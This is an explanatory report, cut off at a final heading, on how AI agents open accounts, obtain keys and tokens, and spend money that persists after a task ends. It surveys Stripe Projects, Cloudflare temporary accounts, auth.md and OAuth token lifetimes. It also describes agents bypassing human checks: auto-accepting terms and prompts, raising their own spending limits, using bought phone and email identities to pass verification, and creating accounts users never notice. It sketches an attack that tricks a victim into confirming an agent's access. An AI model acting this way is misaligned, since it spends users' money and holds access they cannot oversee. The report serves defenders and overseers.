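# Accounts, credentials and funds that AI agents acquire and that outlast the task

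## What an AI agent can acquire during a task and why it lasts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to complete a task. A session is one bounded run of an agent. When a session ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless the agent or the software around it stored something. But the services the agent used keep what it set up with them. A hosting company leaves a customer's account open until someone closes it, and its computers accept a valid key even after the program that first used it has stopped. A lasting resource is an account, credential or sum of money that an agent acquired and that someone can still use after the session. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, usually wants some of these to last and has forgotten about others.

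Until recently, a user who asked an agent to put a small website online would have opened the hosting account, typed in the card number and copied the key across by hand. On 30 April Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, announced that agents could now do this themselves through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool from the payments company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe and describes the site, and the agent picks hosting and a domain from a catalogue of services. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if that email address has none, then returns a key. The agent buys the domain, starts a paid subscription if the site needs one, and publishes the site. The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to add a card or approve a step. The agent never sees the card number, and Stripe by default caps spending at $100 a month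 with any one provider.

So a session of perhaps a few minutes leaves behind a hosting account, a key, a domain and a monthly bill.

### After an hour, a month and a year

All of it still works an hour later because of how Cloudflare built this kind of account. The company also offers a temporary kind, which Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. An agent can open one without signing up, then publish and republish to it for 60 minutes. Cloudflare then deletes the account unless a person follows a link and claims it, which means taking ownership of it.

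The subscription bills again after a month. Daytona, another provider in Stripe's catalogue, rents out isolated computers for running code and renews its customers' plans automatically. The $100 cap is monthly, so one provider can collect $1,200 over a year without exceeding it. The key also keeps working. According to Cloudflare's *Restrict tokens*, the company's keys have no end date unless someone sets one.

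The domain may be the first thing to fail. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, requires the person named as the domain's holder to confirm an email address. If nobody does, Cloudflare has to put the domain on hold and visitors see a placeholder page, according to the company's *FAQ*. This would happen if an agent filled in an address nobody reads.

What happens to the domain after its first year depends on whether automatic renewal is on. According to Cloudflare's *Registrations*, a domain that software buys directly runs for one year with most endings and renews only if the buyer turned renewal on. Cloudflare's *Renew domains* gives the opposite default for the company's domains in general, so whoever is responsible for the site should check the setting. With renewal on, Cloudflare first tries to charge for the second year 30 days before the first one ends. With renewal off, the domain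 still leads visitors to the site for 30 days after it expires, then shows a suspension page for 10 days. For the next 30 days, the holder may be able to buy it back for an extra fee. Five days after that, anyone else can register it. Losing the domain does not affect the hosting account or the key.

### Accounts, keys and tokens

An account is a service's record of a customer, with permissions, data and bills attached. It is stored on the service's computers, so wiping the user's laptop doesn't delete it. Anyone with a valid credential can use the account within that credential's limits. The account lasts until the owner closes it or the service deletes it.

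A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password or an API key. An API key is a secret string that a program attaches to its requests to a service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from software. Cloudflare calls its API keys "API tokens". The user's side keeps a copy of the key, generally in a file, and anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere unless the account holder has restricted it to certain network addresses. The key works until it expires, if it has an expiry date, or until it is revoked, which means deliberately cancelled before it expires. Some services also cancel unused keys. The code-hosting site GitHub, for example, cancels a personal access token, its version of an API key, after a year without use (*Token expiration and revocation*).

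*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with letting a program into an account by giving it the password. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program as well. OAuth replaces the password with a limited grant of access. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then gives the printing service its own credential, which works only for her photos, and the service never learns her password. In the website example, if the user already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare uses OAuth to ask the user to grant Stripe's tool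 access to it.

The printing service receives an access token, which carries stated permissions and a lifetime that is usually short. Google's normally last an hour, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. But the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application stores and exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. At GitHub, an expiring access token lasts eight hours and a refresh token six months, and each exchange produces a new pair, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. An application that makes the exchange at least once every six months can therefore keep its access without asking the person again. Other services may allow longer. The standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has no rule on whether refresh tokens expire, according to the IETF draft *OAuth RT/Authorization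 Expiration* (2025). The lifetime of an access token is therefore a poor guide to how long the access itself will last. Access ends when the refresh token expires or when the person or the service withdraws the grant. At Google, changing the account's password also cancels both kinds of token, with a few exceptions.

All of these credentials are used for both authentication, which proves who is making a request, and authorisation, which decides what the requester may do. When the website agent sends its API key, Cloudflare learns that the request comes from someone holding that key, then checks whether the key's permissions cover an action such as buying a second domain. Neither check establishes that the user wanted a second domain. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues more generally that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because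 the same model can respond differently to the same input.

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest lend them credentials that belong to people. If five agents share one key, the service's records show which key was used but not which agent used it. Their classification also helps explain why so much outlasts the task. An agent's identity as a particular configured deployment lasts for a session or a task, whereas permission delegated by a person lasts as long as the grant. Services attach access to the account or the grant, so the end of the session doesn't affect it.

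### Money

A payment token stands in for card or bank details. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that points to a payment method kept in Stripe's systems and never reveals the card number. It works only for one named seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The agent's side can revoke it at any time, after which the seller cannot charge it. A thief would get much less from stealing the token than from stealing the card.

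*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a cryptocurrency wallet stores private keys, not the coins themselves. A private key is the secret that authorises payments. Wallets come in two kinds. With a custodial wallet, a company, often an exchange, keeps the private key and the customer signs in to an account. The company can stop payments or close the account, much as a bank can. The customer may lose the money if the company goes bankrupt or is hacked.

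With a self-custody wallet, the user or the agent holds the private key directly. Many such wallets also produce a seed phrase, a series of words that can restore the wallet on another device. Anyone with a copy of the key or the phrase can spend everything in the wallet. The SEC bulletin warns that nobody can change or replace a private key once it exists, so if a key leaks, the only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before someone else takes it.

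### How a later session reaches what an earlier one acquired

An agent can't use a key it doesn't know exists, and by default each session starts with no memory of the last. But some agents do have memory that persists across sessions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from agents with no memory and agents whose memory lasts for one session. With persistent memory, a single stored note about where the hosting key is would be enough for the agent to find it again. There are also ways to regain access that don't require the agent to remember anything.

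The simplest thing an agent can acquire that outlasts a task is a file. Stripe's tool writes the keys it collects into the project's folder twice, as plain text in a file named `.env` and as an encrypted copy beside it. It makes the plain-text file readable only by the user's own login on that machine, which helps keep other people out but doesn't stop an agent running under that login. Another file lists the services the project uses. If someone later removes a service, Stripe's tool shuts down the resource but leaves the old credentials in both `.env` and the encrypted copy until someone deletes or overwrites them.

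Deleting the folder doesn't end this access, because the keys are also stored in a password store, in this case one that Stripe runs. If the user is signed in to Stripe on a different computer, an agent there can list the user's projects and pull one into an empty folder. Stripe's tool then writes a new `.env` file and connects to the existing services without creating new ones.

Access to an email inbox can give access to other accounts, because many services send password reset links by email. In the website example, the inbox also matters for the domain, because Cloudflare emails the registered holder a link to approve any change to the holder's name, organisation or email address. The agent may also have acquired an inbox during the task, since Stripe's catalogue includes AgentMail, an email provider.

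A later agent can also use the user's own login, without a stored secret, if it works in a browser or command line where the user is already signed in. Once a user has connected a provider to Stripe, the connection stays authorised until the user removes it, and new projects can reuse it.

Finally, an agent can acquire a key that someone left in code. Programmers keep their files in version control, which preserves every past version, so a key saved there by mistake stays in the history after they delete the line. Stripe's tool automatically excludes its credential files from version control. If a user has saved one anyway, Stripe advises rotating the key immediately (having the provider issue a new one and cancel the old) and only then cleaning up the history. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they turn up in a public repository (a project folder on its site that anyone can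 read), but not in a private one, where an agent working for a company is likely to be reading.

The later session may involve a different agent, a different model or an unrelated task. An agent asked to fix a spelling mistake in the project folder a year later can find a working key to the hosting account there.

### Who owns it, when it expires and who can revoke it

Someone who discovers a lasting resource needs to know who owns it, when it expires and who can revoke it. The owner and the person who can revoke it can be different people. In the domain example, Cloudflare charges the account's payment method, but the owner is the person named as registrant. If the agent supplied no name, Cloudflare uses the default contact that the account holder entered earlier. The registration lasts a year and continues as long as renewals go through. An administrator of the Cloudflare account can delete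 the domain early, though Cloudflare gives no refund.

Expiry works even if everyone has forgotten about the resource, but it may come too late or cut off a site that people still use. Revocation can come at the right moment, but only if somebody knows the resource exists and has the authority to cancel it. The table gives the usual answers for six kinds of resource. Where practice varies, the answers are based on the services above.

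| Resource | Who owns it | When it expires | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting account | The customer; a temporary account has no owner until a person claims it | No fixed date; 60 minutes for an unclaimed temporary account | The owner or the service, by closing it |
| API key | The account holder, although anyone with a copy can use it | No date by default at Cloudflare; after a year without use at GitHub | The account holder or the service |
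| OAuth access (access token and refresh token) | The person who granted it keeps the account; the application holds the tokens | Access token: about one hour at Google, eight at GitHub. Refresh token: six months at GitHub, with no rule in the standard | The person who granted it or the service |
| Payment token | The buyer owns the card or bank account behind it | At the time set on issue | The agent's side, which issued it |
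| Domain | The registrant | After one year with most endings, unless it renews | An administrator of the account, by deleting it; the registrar can also suspend it |
| Self-custody wallet | In practice, whoever holds the private key | Never | Nobody; a holder of the key can only move the money |

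## Letting an agent sign up for a service

How an agent opens an account largely determines who owns it and whether it ever closes by itself. An agent can fill in the same sign-up form a person would, or use one of the routes that companies built for agents in 2026. Some routes create an account that belongs to a known person from the start, while others create one that nobody owns until a person claims it.

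### Filling in the ordinary form

Companies designed their sign-up forms for people. When an agent with no account sends a request to a service's API, the service refuses the request. The agent can then give up or ask the user to open a browser, create an account, generate an API key and paste it back, according to *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies.

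An agent that can control a browser may get further on its own. It enters the user's email address, makes up a password and submits the form, and the service emails the user a confirmation link. In practice the account is the user's from then on, because whoever reads that inbox can reset the password. The account usually has no end date. If the agent can also read the inbox, it can follow the confirmation link itself, and the user may never notice the new account. Some services ask for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that an agent working in the background gets stuck at this step.

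Notte, which sells browser automation, offers a way past that obstacle. *Self-Sufficient AI Agents with Notte Agent Identities* (Lucas, 2025) describes giving an agent its own email address, real phone number and password store. The agent enters the address and number in the form, then gets the confirmation link from its inbox and the code from its text messages. It saves the new password for future sessions.

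The service's records list an inbox and a phone number that Notte supplies, so the user controls the account only while they control the identity at Notte. If they cancel the identity but keep the account, password resets could go to an address they can't read. An agent may also be able to assemble an identity from separate services, since Stripe's catalogue includes both AgentMail and AgentPhone.

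Lucas suggests using the identities to create new accounts for software tests, which is harmless enough, and to manage several accounts on a shopping site, which many sites forbid. Lucas also promises that these identities won't get blocked as disposable ones do, but this is a seller's claim, and Lucas gives no success rate.

### Stripe Projects

Under the protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe launched in April 2026, an agent signs up for a service without seeing a form. It runs a command to read a catalogue of providers, products and prices. Stripe checks each provider's list every ten minutes, according to Mestci (2026) in *Stripe*, a post for the hosting company Render.

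As in the website example, the provider opens an account for a new customer or asks an existing customer to approve access. Once the account is ready, the agent makes a separate request for a product, such as a database, and the provider creates it and returns the credentials. For a paid product, Stripe includes a payment token that the provider can charge.

The new account belongs to the user from the start. Mestci describes it as the developer's account, not Stripe's, and the provider still bills for the service. Yip explains in *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects* that E2B, which rents out isolated computers for running code, also wanted everything to sit in the user's own account. If the user already had an account with the provider, they keep it, and Stripe's tool gets permission to use it. Legal ownership can be less clear, for instance if an employee signs in to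 Stripe with a personal email address.

The user may own the account without knowing about it. Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms, but Stripe's tool has one option that accepts a provider's terms without asking and another that accepts confirmation prompts automatically. Agents run the same commands as people, so they can use both. A user can also add a card and connect providers before the session, so that no browser window interrupts the agent. Stripe instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand for anything in the catalogue. Someone who asks for "a database" could therefore become the customer of a company they have never heard of, and the account stays open until somebody closes it.

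#### What the spending limit covers

The $100 monthly limit applies to each provider separately, so a user with three providers could pay up to $300, as Stripe's example shows. With more than 60 providers in the catalogue, an agent that used them all could in principle spend about $6,000 a month without exceeding any limit. A user who wants to spend at most $100 in total has to set provider limits that add up to $100.

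The default may also be lower than $100. Kernel, which rents out browsers to agents, warns in its documentation for Stripe Projects that the monthly limit is often $50. Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so the charge fails unless the user raises the limit first. Kernel may keep existing customers on their current billing arrangements to avoid charging them twice. Stripe's limit presumably doesn't cover those bills, because Kernel doesn't collect them with Stripe's payment token.

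Reaching the limit doesn't necessarily stop the service. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* warns that what happens next depends on the provider. A busy website could keep running up charges that the token can't pay. Cloudflare offers budget alerts, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* reports a complaint from the programmer Simon Willison that the company still had no hard cap on bills.

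The user changes a limit with another Stripe command, which has an option to skip the prompts. An agent that can run Stripe's other commands may well be able to run this one too. The limit protects well against an agent that buys dozens of domains by mistake, but the user would need software that requires a person's approval before running the command to stop an agent from raising its own limit.

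#### Other companies in Stripe's place

Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users do what Stripe does. A company that sells a coding agent, for instance, could open a hosting account for a customer with one request. The customer then depends on that company to have checked the customer's identity.

Stripe is also testing an API that lets selected platforms use its catalogue for their own customers. Each customer gets a Stripe account, which owns the resources, the credentials and the connections to providers. Stripe may ask the customer for a legal name, a date of birth and a one-time code sent by email.

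Stripe's rules for these platforms are stricter than its command-line tool. The platforms must never let an agent call the API directly, and they should get a person's approval before connecting a provider, creating a resource or raising a limit. They should also read the catalogue again just before each purchase and ask for approval again if the price or terms have changed. But each platform has to build the approval step itself, so the protection depends on how well it does that.

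### Registering through auth.md

Stripe Projects works only with providers in Stripe's catalogue. WorkOS released auth.md on 21 May 2026 as an open protocol that any service can adopt. The service uses a text file on its website, called `auth.md`, to tell agents how to register and which permissions they can request. An agent that tries to use the service without an account gets an error that points to the same information in machine-readable form.

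WorkOS has changed the protocol since the launch. In the current version, described in WorkOS's *For apps*, the agent sends its registration to an address ending in `/agent/identity`. If registration succeeds, the agent receives an identity assertion, a statement signed by the service identifying the registration the agent belongs to. The agent exchanges the assertion for an access token, which lasts an hour in WorkOS's examples. It can repeat the exchange until the assertion expires, so the service issues no refresh token.

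#### The agent's provider vouches for the user

If a user already has an account with the company that runs their agent, that company could vouch for them. WorkOS names OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as examples. The user agrees to share their identity, and the company signs a short-lived statement containing the user's verified email address or phone number.

The service checks that the signature comes from a company on its approved list and that the statement names this service. It rejects any statement it has seen before and, by default, any statement for a user who last signed in more than an hour ago. Then it looks for the user's account. If the same company has already vouched for this user and the service has linked the two, the agent gets access immediately. If the user has no account, the service can create one that belongs to the user from the start.

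If an account with the same email address already exists but has no earlier link, WorkOS tells services to make the user sign in and confirm the link before connecting the agent. Otherwise, any approved company could name a victim's address and take over the victim's account. Services still have to trust the approved companies, because an attacker who broke into one could misuse every link its users had already confirmed.

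#### The user confirms the registration

If the agent's provider can't vouch for its users, the agent can give the service the user's email address. The service returns a six-digit code and a link, and the agent passes both to the user. The user opens the link, signs in with that address and types the code into the service's page. WorkOS recommends that the code expire within ten minutes. The agent keeps checking whether the user has finished, then collects its access token. Until the user confirms, the agent has no access, and any existing account stays under the user's sole control.

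#### The agent registers anonymously

An agent can also register without naming anyone. The service immediately gives it limited rights, such as permission to read but not write, and a claim token, which is a secret the agent can use later to start a claim. Nobody owns the registration yet. If the user wants to keep it, the agent sends the claim token and the user's email address, and the user signs in and types a code as before. The registration then belongs to the user, and the service cancels the old access tokens and issues one with fuller rights. If nobody claims the registration, it expires at a time the service has chosen.

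WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, the guide to its hosted product, advises services to require confirmation every time if their documents and settings belong to individual users. It suggests that anonymous registration is a better fit for resources that an organisation owns.

#### What changed after the launch

At launch, the registration address was `/agent-auth` and the code went in the opposite direction, from the user to the agent. The service emailed the user a link to a page that showed the code, the user read it to the agent, and the agent submitted it. Services could also issue API keys instead of access tokens.

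In WorkOS's *auth.md*, the sample code for the protocol, an anonymous agent received an API key, and the service gave that key more permissions when the user claimed the registration. Anyone who had already copied the key gained those permissions too. Cancelling the old tokens when the user claims the registration prevents this. The current guide still warns about the problem, apparently because the warning dates from the earlier design, so a company adopting auth.md should test whether old tokens stop working.

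WorkOS's hosted product still has the user read the code back to the agent. It also lets each service choose between short-lived access tokens and long-lived API keys, so how long an agent's credential works depends on the service, even among services that support auth.md.

### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

Cloudflare's temporary accounts, introduced in June 2026, don't require even an email address. An agent typically learns of them when it tries to publish something with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, without being signed in. Wrangler prints a suggestion to run the command again with the option `--temporary`. If the agent does, Wrangler opens an account, publishes the site, and prints the site's address and a claim link. It also prints a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms. In a background session, only the agent is likely to read that notice.

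Suppose an agent does this at 2:00 for a user who wants a registration page for a village fair. The page goes live with a small database for people's names. At 2:20 the agent corrects a date and publishes again to the same account. Nobody owns the account yet, though Wrangler has stored its key and claim link on the agent's machine. At 2:40 the user opens the link, signs in to Cloudflare and claims the account. The page and the database now belong to the user and have no deadline. To publish further changes with Wrangler, the user also has to sign in to Wrangler.

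Suppose the user is in a meeting and doesn't open the link until 2:57. They have no Cloudflare account, and at 3:00 they are still creating one. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* says that the user must finish the claim within 60 minutes, not just open the link. So Cloudflare deletes the account, the page and the database, including the names of everyone who had registered. The agent can publish the page again from its own copy of the code, but it can't restore the names unless it saved them elsewhere. The new page will probably have a different address too, because the address includes the temporary account's name.

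Cloudflare limits what an agent can build this way. For example, a temporary account can hold one database of up to 100 megabytes and a site of up to 1,000 files. The company recommends a permanent account for anything in regular use.

### How the routes compare

The table shows what each route asks of the user and what it leaves behind if nobody does anything further.

| Route | What the user has to do | Default lifetime | Default owner |
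|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form with the user's email | Often confirm an email or enter a code | Usually no end date | The user |
| Ordinary form with an identity from Notte | Set up the identity beforehand | Usually no end date | Whoever controls the identity |
| Stripe Projects | Sign in to Stripe; add a card for paid products; approve access to an existing account | No end date | The user |
| auth.md, provider vouches | Agree to share identity; sign in to link an existing account | The service decides for the account; about an hour for each access token | The user |
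| auth.md, user confirms | Sign in and type a code | The service decides for the account; about an hour for each access token | The user |
| auth.md, anonymous | Nothing until the claim | Until the service's deadline | Nobody until the claim |
| Cloudflare temporary account | Nothing until the claim | 60 minutes | Nobody until the claim |

Anonymous registrations and temporary accounts require nothing from the user at first, but they disappear if forgotten. Stripe Projects requires very little once the user has signed in, and its accounts don't disappear. Someone worried about forgotten accounts should probably check those first, along with any that agents opened under their own identities.

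### When sign-up goes wrong

#### Duplicate accounts

Stripe Projects matches customers by email address, so a user who signs in to Stripe with a personal address but has a Cloudflare account under a work address will get a second Cloudflare account. The new site will be in the new account, while the user's other sites, and perhaps their colleagues, are in the original one.

A lost connection can also lead to duplicates. Suppose a platform uses Stripe's new API to request a paid database and never receives the answer. The provider may already have created the database, in which case a second request could produce another database and another bill. Programmers often avoid this by attaching a unique label to each request, so that the server recognises a repeat and ignores it. Stripe's API doesn't offer this yet. Stripe tells platforms to record each request before sending it, check what exists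 after a failure, and get a person's approval before trying again.

A similar problem arises if a customer has two active connections to the same provider. The request for a database specifies only the provider, so the platform can't choose which account receives it. Stripe tells platforms to stop and have someone review the connections.

Clear records make duplicates easier to find. Yip describes developers giving a key a name like "agent-testing-foo-1234" and hoping to remember later which agent uses it. WorkOS suggests that services label whatever an agent creates as agent-made and record whether a person has claimed it.

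#### An unclaimed account that somebody needed

Chatterjee and colleagues present temporary accounts as a solution for background agents, which run unattended. But that is also when users are most likely to claim an account too late. If an agent publishes a site at 3:00 a.m., Cloudflare deletes it at 4:00, and the user finds a dead link in the morning.

The agent can publish again and produce a new claim link when the user is awake. This works well for a simple page but doesn't help if people have already entered data. For anything that collects data, having the user sign in before the agent starts is safer. With auth.md, a service can set a longer deadline for anonymous registrations, and an agent can request a new code if the first one expires. A longer deadline also leaves more abandoned registrations usable at any one time.

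#### A claim link that reaches the wrong person

Anyone with the claim link to a temporary Cloudflare account can take ownership of the account. If the agent posts the link in a group chat or writes it to a shared log, a stranger can claim the site and its data before the user does. Cloudflare tells platforms to show the link only to the intended user and to keep it out of logs and analytics.

Wrangler saves the temporary account's details in a folder belonging to the computer's current user and reuses them until they expire. So if a company ran agents for several customers under one login, an agent working for one customer could publish to another customer's account and receive the claim link for that account. Cloudflare warns platforms not to share the folder between users.

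A leaked code is less dangerous with auth.md, because the service ties the claim to an email address and rejects anyone who signs in with a different one. WorkOS's hosted product lets companies show the code on their own page, but WorkOS warns them to sign the user in before showing it. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the page could claim the agent.

The email check doesn't protect users who are tricked into completing it for an attacker. An attacker's agent could register with a victim's address and send the victim the link and code with a plausible story. If the victim signed in and typed the code, the agent would get access to the victim's account. The best defence is probably a confirmation page that clearly shows which agent is asking for access and what it will be able to do.

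#### Abuse of free sign-up

Free accounts are worth money to someone who can open many of them. Kernel's free plan includes $5 of credit a month, so 100 accounts would provide $500 of browser time each month. Kernel requires a verified email address for its paid plans, and customers who come through Stripe Projects also need a Stripe account. Requiring a verified email address or phone number is a weaker barrier when companies such as Notte sell them ready for agents to use.

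For anonymous registration, WorkOS suggests that a service accept no more than five requests an hour from one network address and 100 an hour in total. The overall limit reduces the damage an attacker with many addresses can do, but it also lets the attacker shut out everyone else for the rest of the hour by making five requests from each of 20 addresses. WorkOS also advises services to let requests through if the system that counts them fails, so that a fault doesn't turn away real customers.

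Before Cloudflare opens a temporary account, it makes the agent's computer complete a long calculation. The computer applies a hash function to a random value from Cloudflare, then applies the function again to each new result. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can predict without running the function. Cloudflare's example has 8,000 stretches of 2,000 steps each, or 16 million steps in all. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a single calculation.

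The work probably takes an ordinary computer seconds or tens of seconds, which hardly matters to someone publishing one site but adds up for someone opening thousands of accounts. An attacker with many computers can still solve many challenges at once, so Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can create temporary accounts and may reject requests that fail other checks.

### How widely agents use these routes

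The number of companies taking part in Stripe Projects has grown quickly. There were 49 when Banna, Stripe's product lead for the service, wrote *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, and Stripe now lists more than 60. Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that come through Stripe's command-line tool. That figure covers all uses of the tool, including by programmers' agents working on ordinary payment software. It doesn't measure how many accounts agents have opened with other companies, or how many of those accounts anyone still uses.

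## Setting the scope and lifetime of keys and tokens

An agent that has an account still needs a credential to use it. Someone has to set the credential's scope (what it permits) and lifetime (how long it works). Otherwise the service's defaults apply, and the credential may never expire.

### Five ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its principal's login. This takes no setup, and the agent can do whatever the task turns out to require. But it can also do everything else the person can, and the service's records may not show which of them did what. If the person pastes a password or key into the conversation, copies can end up in the chat history, in logs, in the agent's memory and in code it writes, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*.

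A service account belongs to software instead of a person. It keeps working when an employee leaves, so it suits jobs that run every night. If several agents share one, it needs all the permissions their tasks require, so each agent has more access than its task requires.

An agent can use a long-lived API key with no person present and without interrupting a task to renew it. Such a key is also often the only credential a service offers. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 53% relied on API keys or similar fixed tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. But according to Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, such a key carries no information about the task, the person behind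 it or the agent using it.

A short-lived token can name both the agent and the person it acts for. The service can then apply that person's permissions and record which agent acted, and the token soon expires even if no one remembers to revoke it. But the company needs a server that issues such tokens, and the service has to accept them. The permissions are also still crude. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission to send email doesn't specify who may receive it or why.

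Finally, a broker can keep the secret and add it to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it. This works even with services that only offer long-lived keys, but the company has to trust the broker with all the keys.

For a company with many agents, short-lived tokens are probably the best choice wherever services accept them, with a broker for the rest.

### Token exchange and identity assertion grants

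Token exchange is an extension of OAuth in which a program hands one token to a server and gets back another, perhaps for a different service or with fewer permissions. The request can identify both the agent and the person it acts for.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on this for organisations that have an identity provider, a central system through which employees sign in to many applications. The grant is usually abbreviated ID-JAG. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise this week's customer complaints, which the company stores in an outside ticketing service.

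1. The employee signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider. The provider gives the application an identity assertion, a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The application sends the statement back to the provider and asks for access to the ticketing service. The provider checks the company's rules on whether this application may act for this employee there. If it may, the provider signs a grant that names the employee, the application, the ticketing service and usually the permissions.
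3. The application presents the grant to the ticketing service and proves its own identity. The service checks the signature and confirms that the grant names both this service and this application. It can still refuse or reduce the permissions. Otherwise it issues an access token.
4. The agent uses the access token to read the complaints.

The employee doesn't have to approve anything at the ticketing service, because the company has already decided what the agent may do. The route in auth.md where the agent's provider vouches for the user works similarly.

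In the draft's example, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours. The ticketing service shouldn't issue a refresh token, so the application has to return to the identity provider when its access token expires. If the employee has left the company, the provider can refuse a new grant, although an access token issued that morning may work until the next day. The application may also hold a refresh token from the identity provider, which it can use to get new grants without involving the employee. In one of the draft's examples, that refresh token lasts 14 days. A company that wants to limit how long an agent has access therefore needs to check the lifetimes of the grant, the access token and the refresh token.

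The draft only partly solves the problem of naming the agent. The grant always names the application, but an employee might run ten agents in it. An optional field can name the particular agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for using it to later work. They warn that an application could otherwise combine a real employee's statement with an unrelated agent's token and exaggerate what the agent is allowed to do.

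An ID-JAG can also leave an account behind. If the grant names an employee the ticketing service has no record of, the service may immediately create an account for them. The access token expires within a day, but the account remains, even though the employee may never have visited the service.

This method works only between systems the company has already connected, so it wouldn't help an agent that finds a new hosting company on its own. Parecki and colleagues also recommend it only for applications that can keep their own credentials secret. That excludes many programs that run on a user's laptop, which should instead send the user to a browser to approve access. The draft expired on 22 November 2026, as IETF drafts do after six months unless a new version replaces them. According to Ganesan, identity providers have already adopted the method for agents.

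### Identities for running programs

In the third step above, the application has to prove its own identity. If it uses a password stored in a file, the company still has a long-lived secret to protect. Workload identity avoids the need for that secret by identifying a running program, or workload, from where and how it runs.

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is free software that implements it. An administrator first registers which programs should have which identities. A helper on each machine uses information from the operating system to check which program is requesting an identity, then gives it a signed identity document that may last only minutes. The helper replaces the document before it expires. When the program stops, the renewals stop, and the last document soon expires without anyone having to clean it up.

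This also deals with what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which a program seems to need a credential to get its first credential. They recommend that the first identity prove only which program is running. The program would then request separate permission for each action, so a thief who stole the first identity couldn't use it for everything.

A workload identity doesn't show the ticketing service which employee the agent is working for, so companies need to combine it with something like an ID-JAG. Ganesan adds that workload identities suit cloud servers better than developers' laptops.

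### How credentials build up

If agents create credentials at a steady rate, the number that work at any moment levels off at the creation rate multiplied by the average lifetime. Suppose a company's agents create 40 keys a day. If each key lasts 90 days, the total levels off at 40 × 90 = 3,600, because from then on 40 keys expire each day as 40 new ones are created. If each key lasts an hour, or 1/24 of a day, the average is 40 ÷ 24, or about 1.7. If keys never expire, the total keeps growing by 40 a day.

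| Lifetime of each key | Working keys at 40 new keys a day |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.14 on average |
| 1 hour | 1.7 on average |
| 24 hours | 40 |
| 90 days | 3,600 |
| 1 year | 14,600 |
| No expiry | 14,600 after one year, 29,200 after two, and so on |

A few long-lived keys can account for most of the keys that work at any given time. Suppose a company issues 40 keys a day, of which 39 last an hour and one lasts a year. After a year, 365 year-long keys will be working at once, compared with fewer than two hour-long keys on average. Shortening the hour-long keys to five minutes would make almost no difference, so the company should look for the year-long keys first.

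When an agent can renew its access, the lifetime that matters is the refresh token's. GitHub's access tokens last eight hours and its refresh tokens last six months. If 40 agents a day each received one of each and then stopped, about 13 access tokens and more than 7,000 refresh tokens would work at any time.

The count gives every key equal weight, but a key that can read one public calendar poses far less risk than one that can delete a database. A company should therefore give the shortest lifetimes to the keys that can do the most damage.

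### Keys that outlive the token that created them

A derived credential is one that someone creates by using an existing credential. Suppose that at 2:00 an agent receives a one-hour token for a hosting account, with permission to create keys. At 2:50 it creates a key so that the website can reach its database. The token expires at 3:00, but the key has its own lifetime, and if the service follows Cloudflare's default, the key never expires.

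Even without a second key, revoking a token can leave its effects in place. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that starts a lasting job, which then runs without it. A token can also authorise the first stage of an operation whose final stage never checks the token again.

One remedy is for every token to point to the token it was derived from. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a service that follows these pointers back to the original each time it receives a token. Cancelling a token then cancels every token derived from it. The check takes longer with each generation of tokens. It also has to cover ordinary API keys, or the agent in the example could still leave a key behind.

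Another approach is to make derived tokens more restricted than the originals. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions. An agent that hands part of its task to a second agent can pass on a copy that works only for one address and only until 2:30.

A key may outlast the token that created it, and the default lifetimes at Google, GitHub and Cloudflare don't show whether it does. The person responsible for an agent can find out by creating a key with a test token, cancelling the token and trying the key. If the key still works, it's safest to have a person, not an agent, create any keys a task needs at that service, and to give each one an end date.

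### How many leaked keys still work

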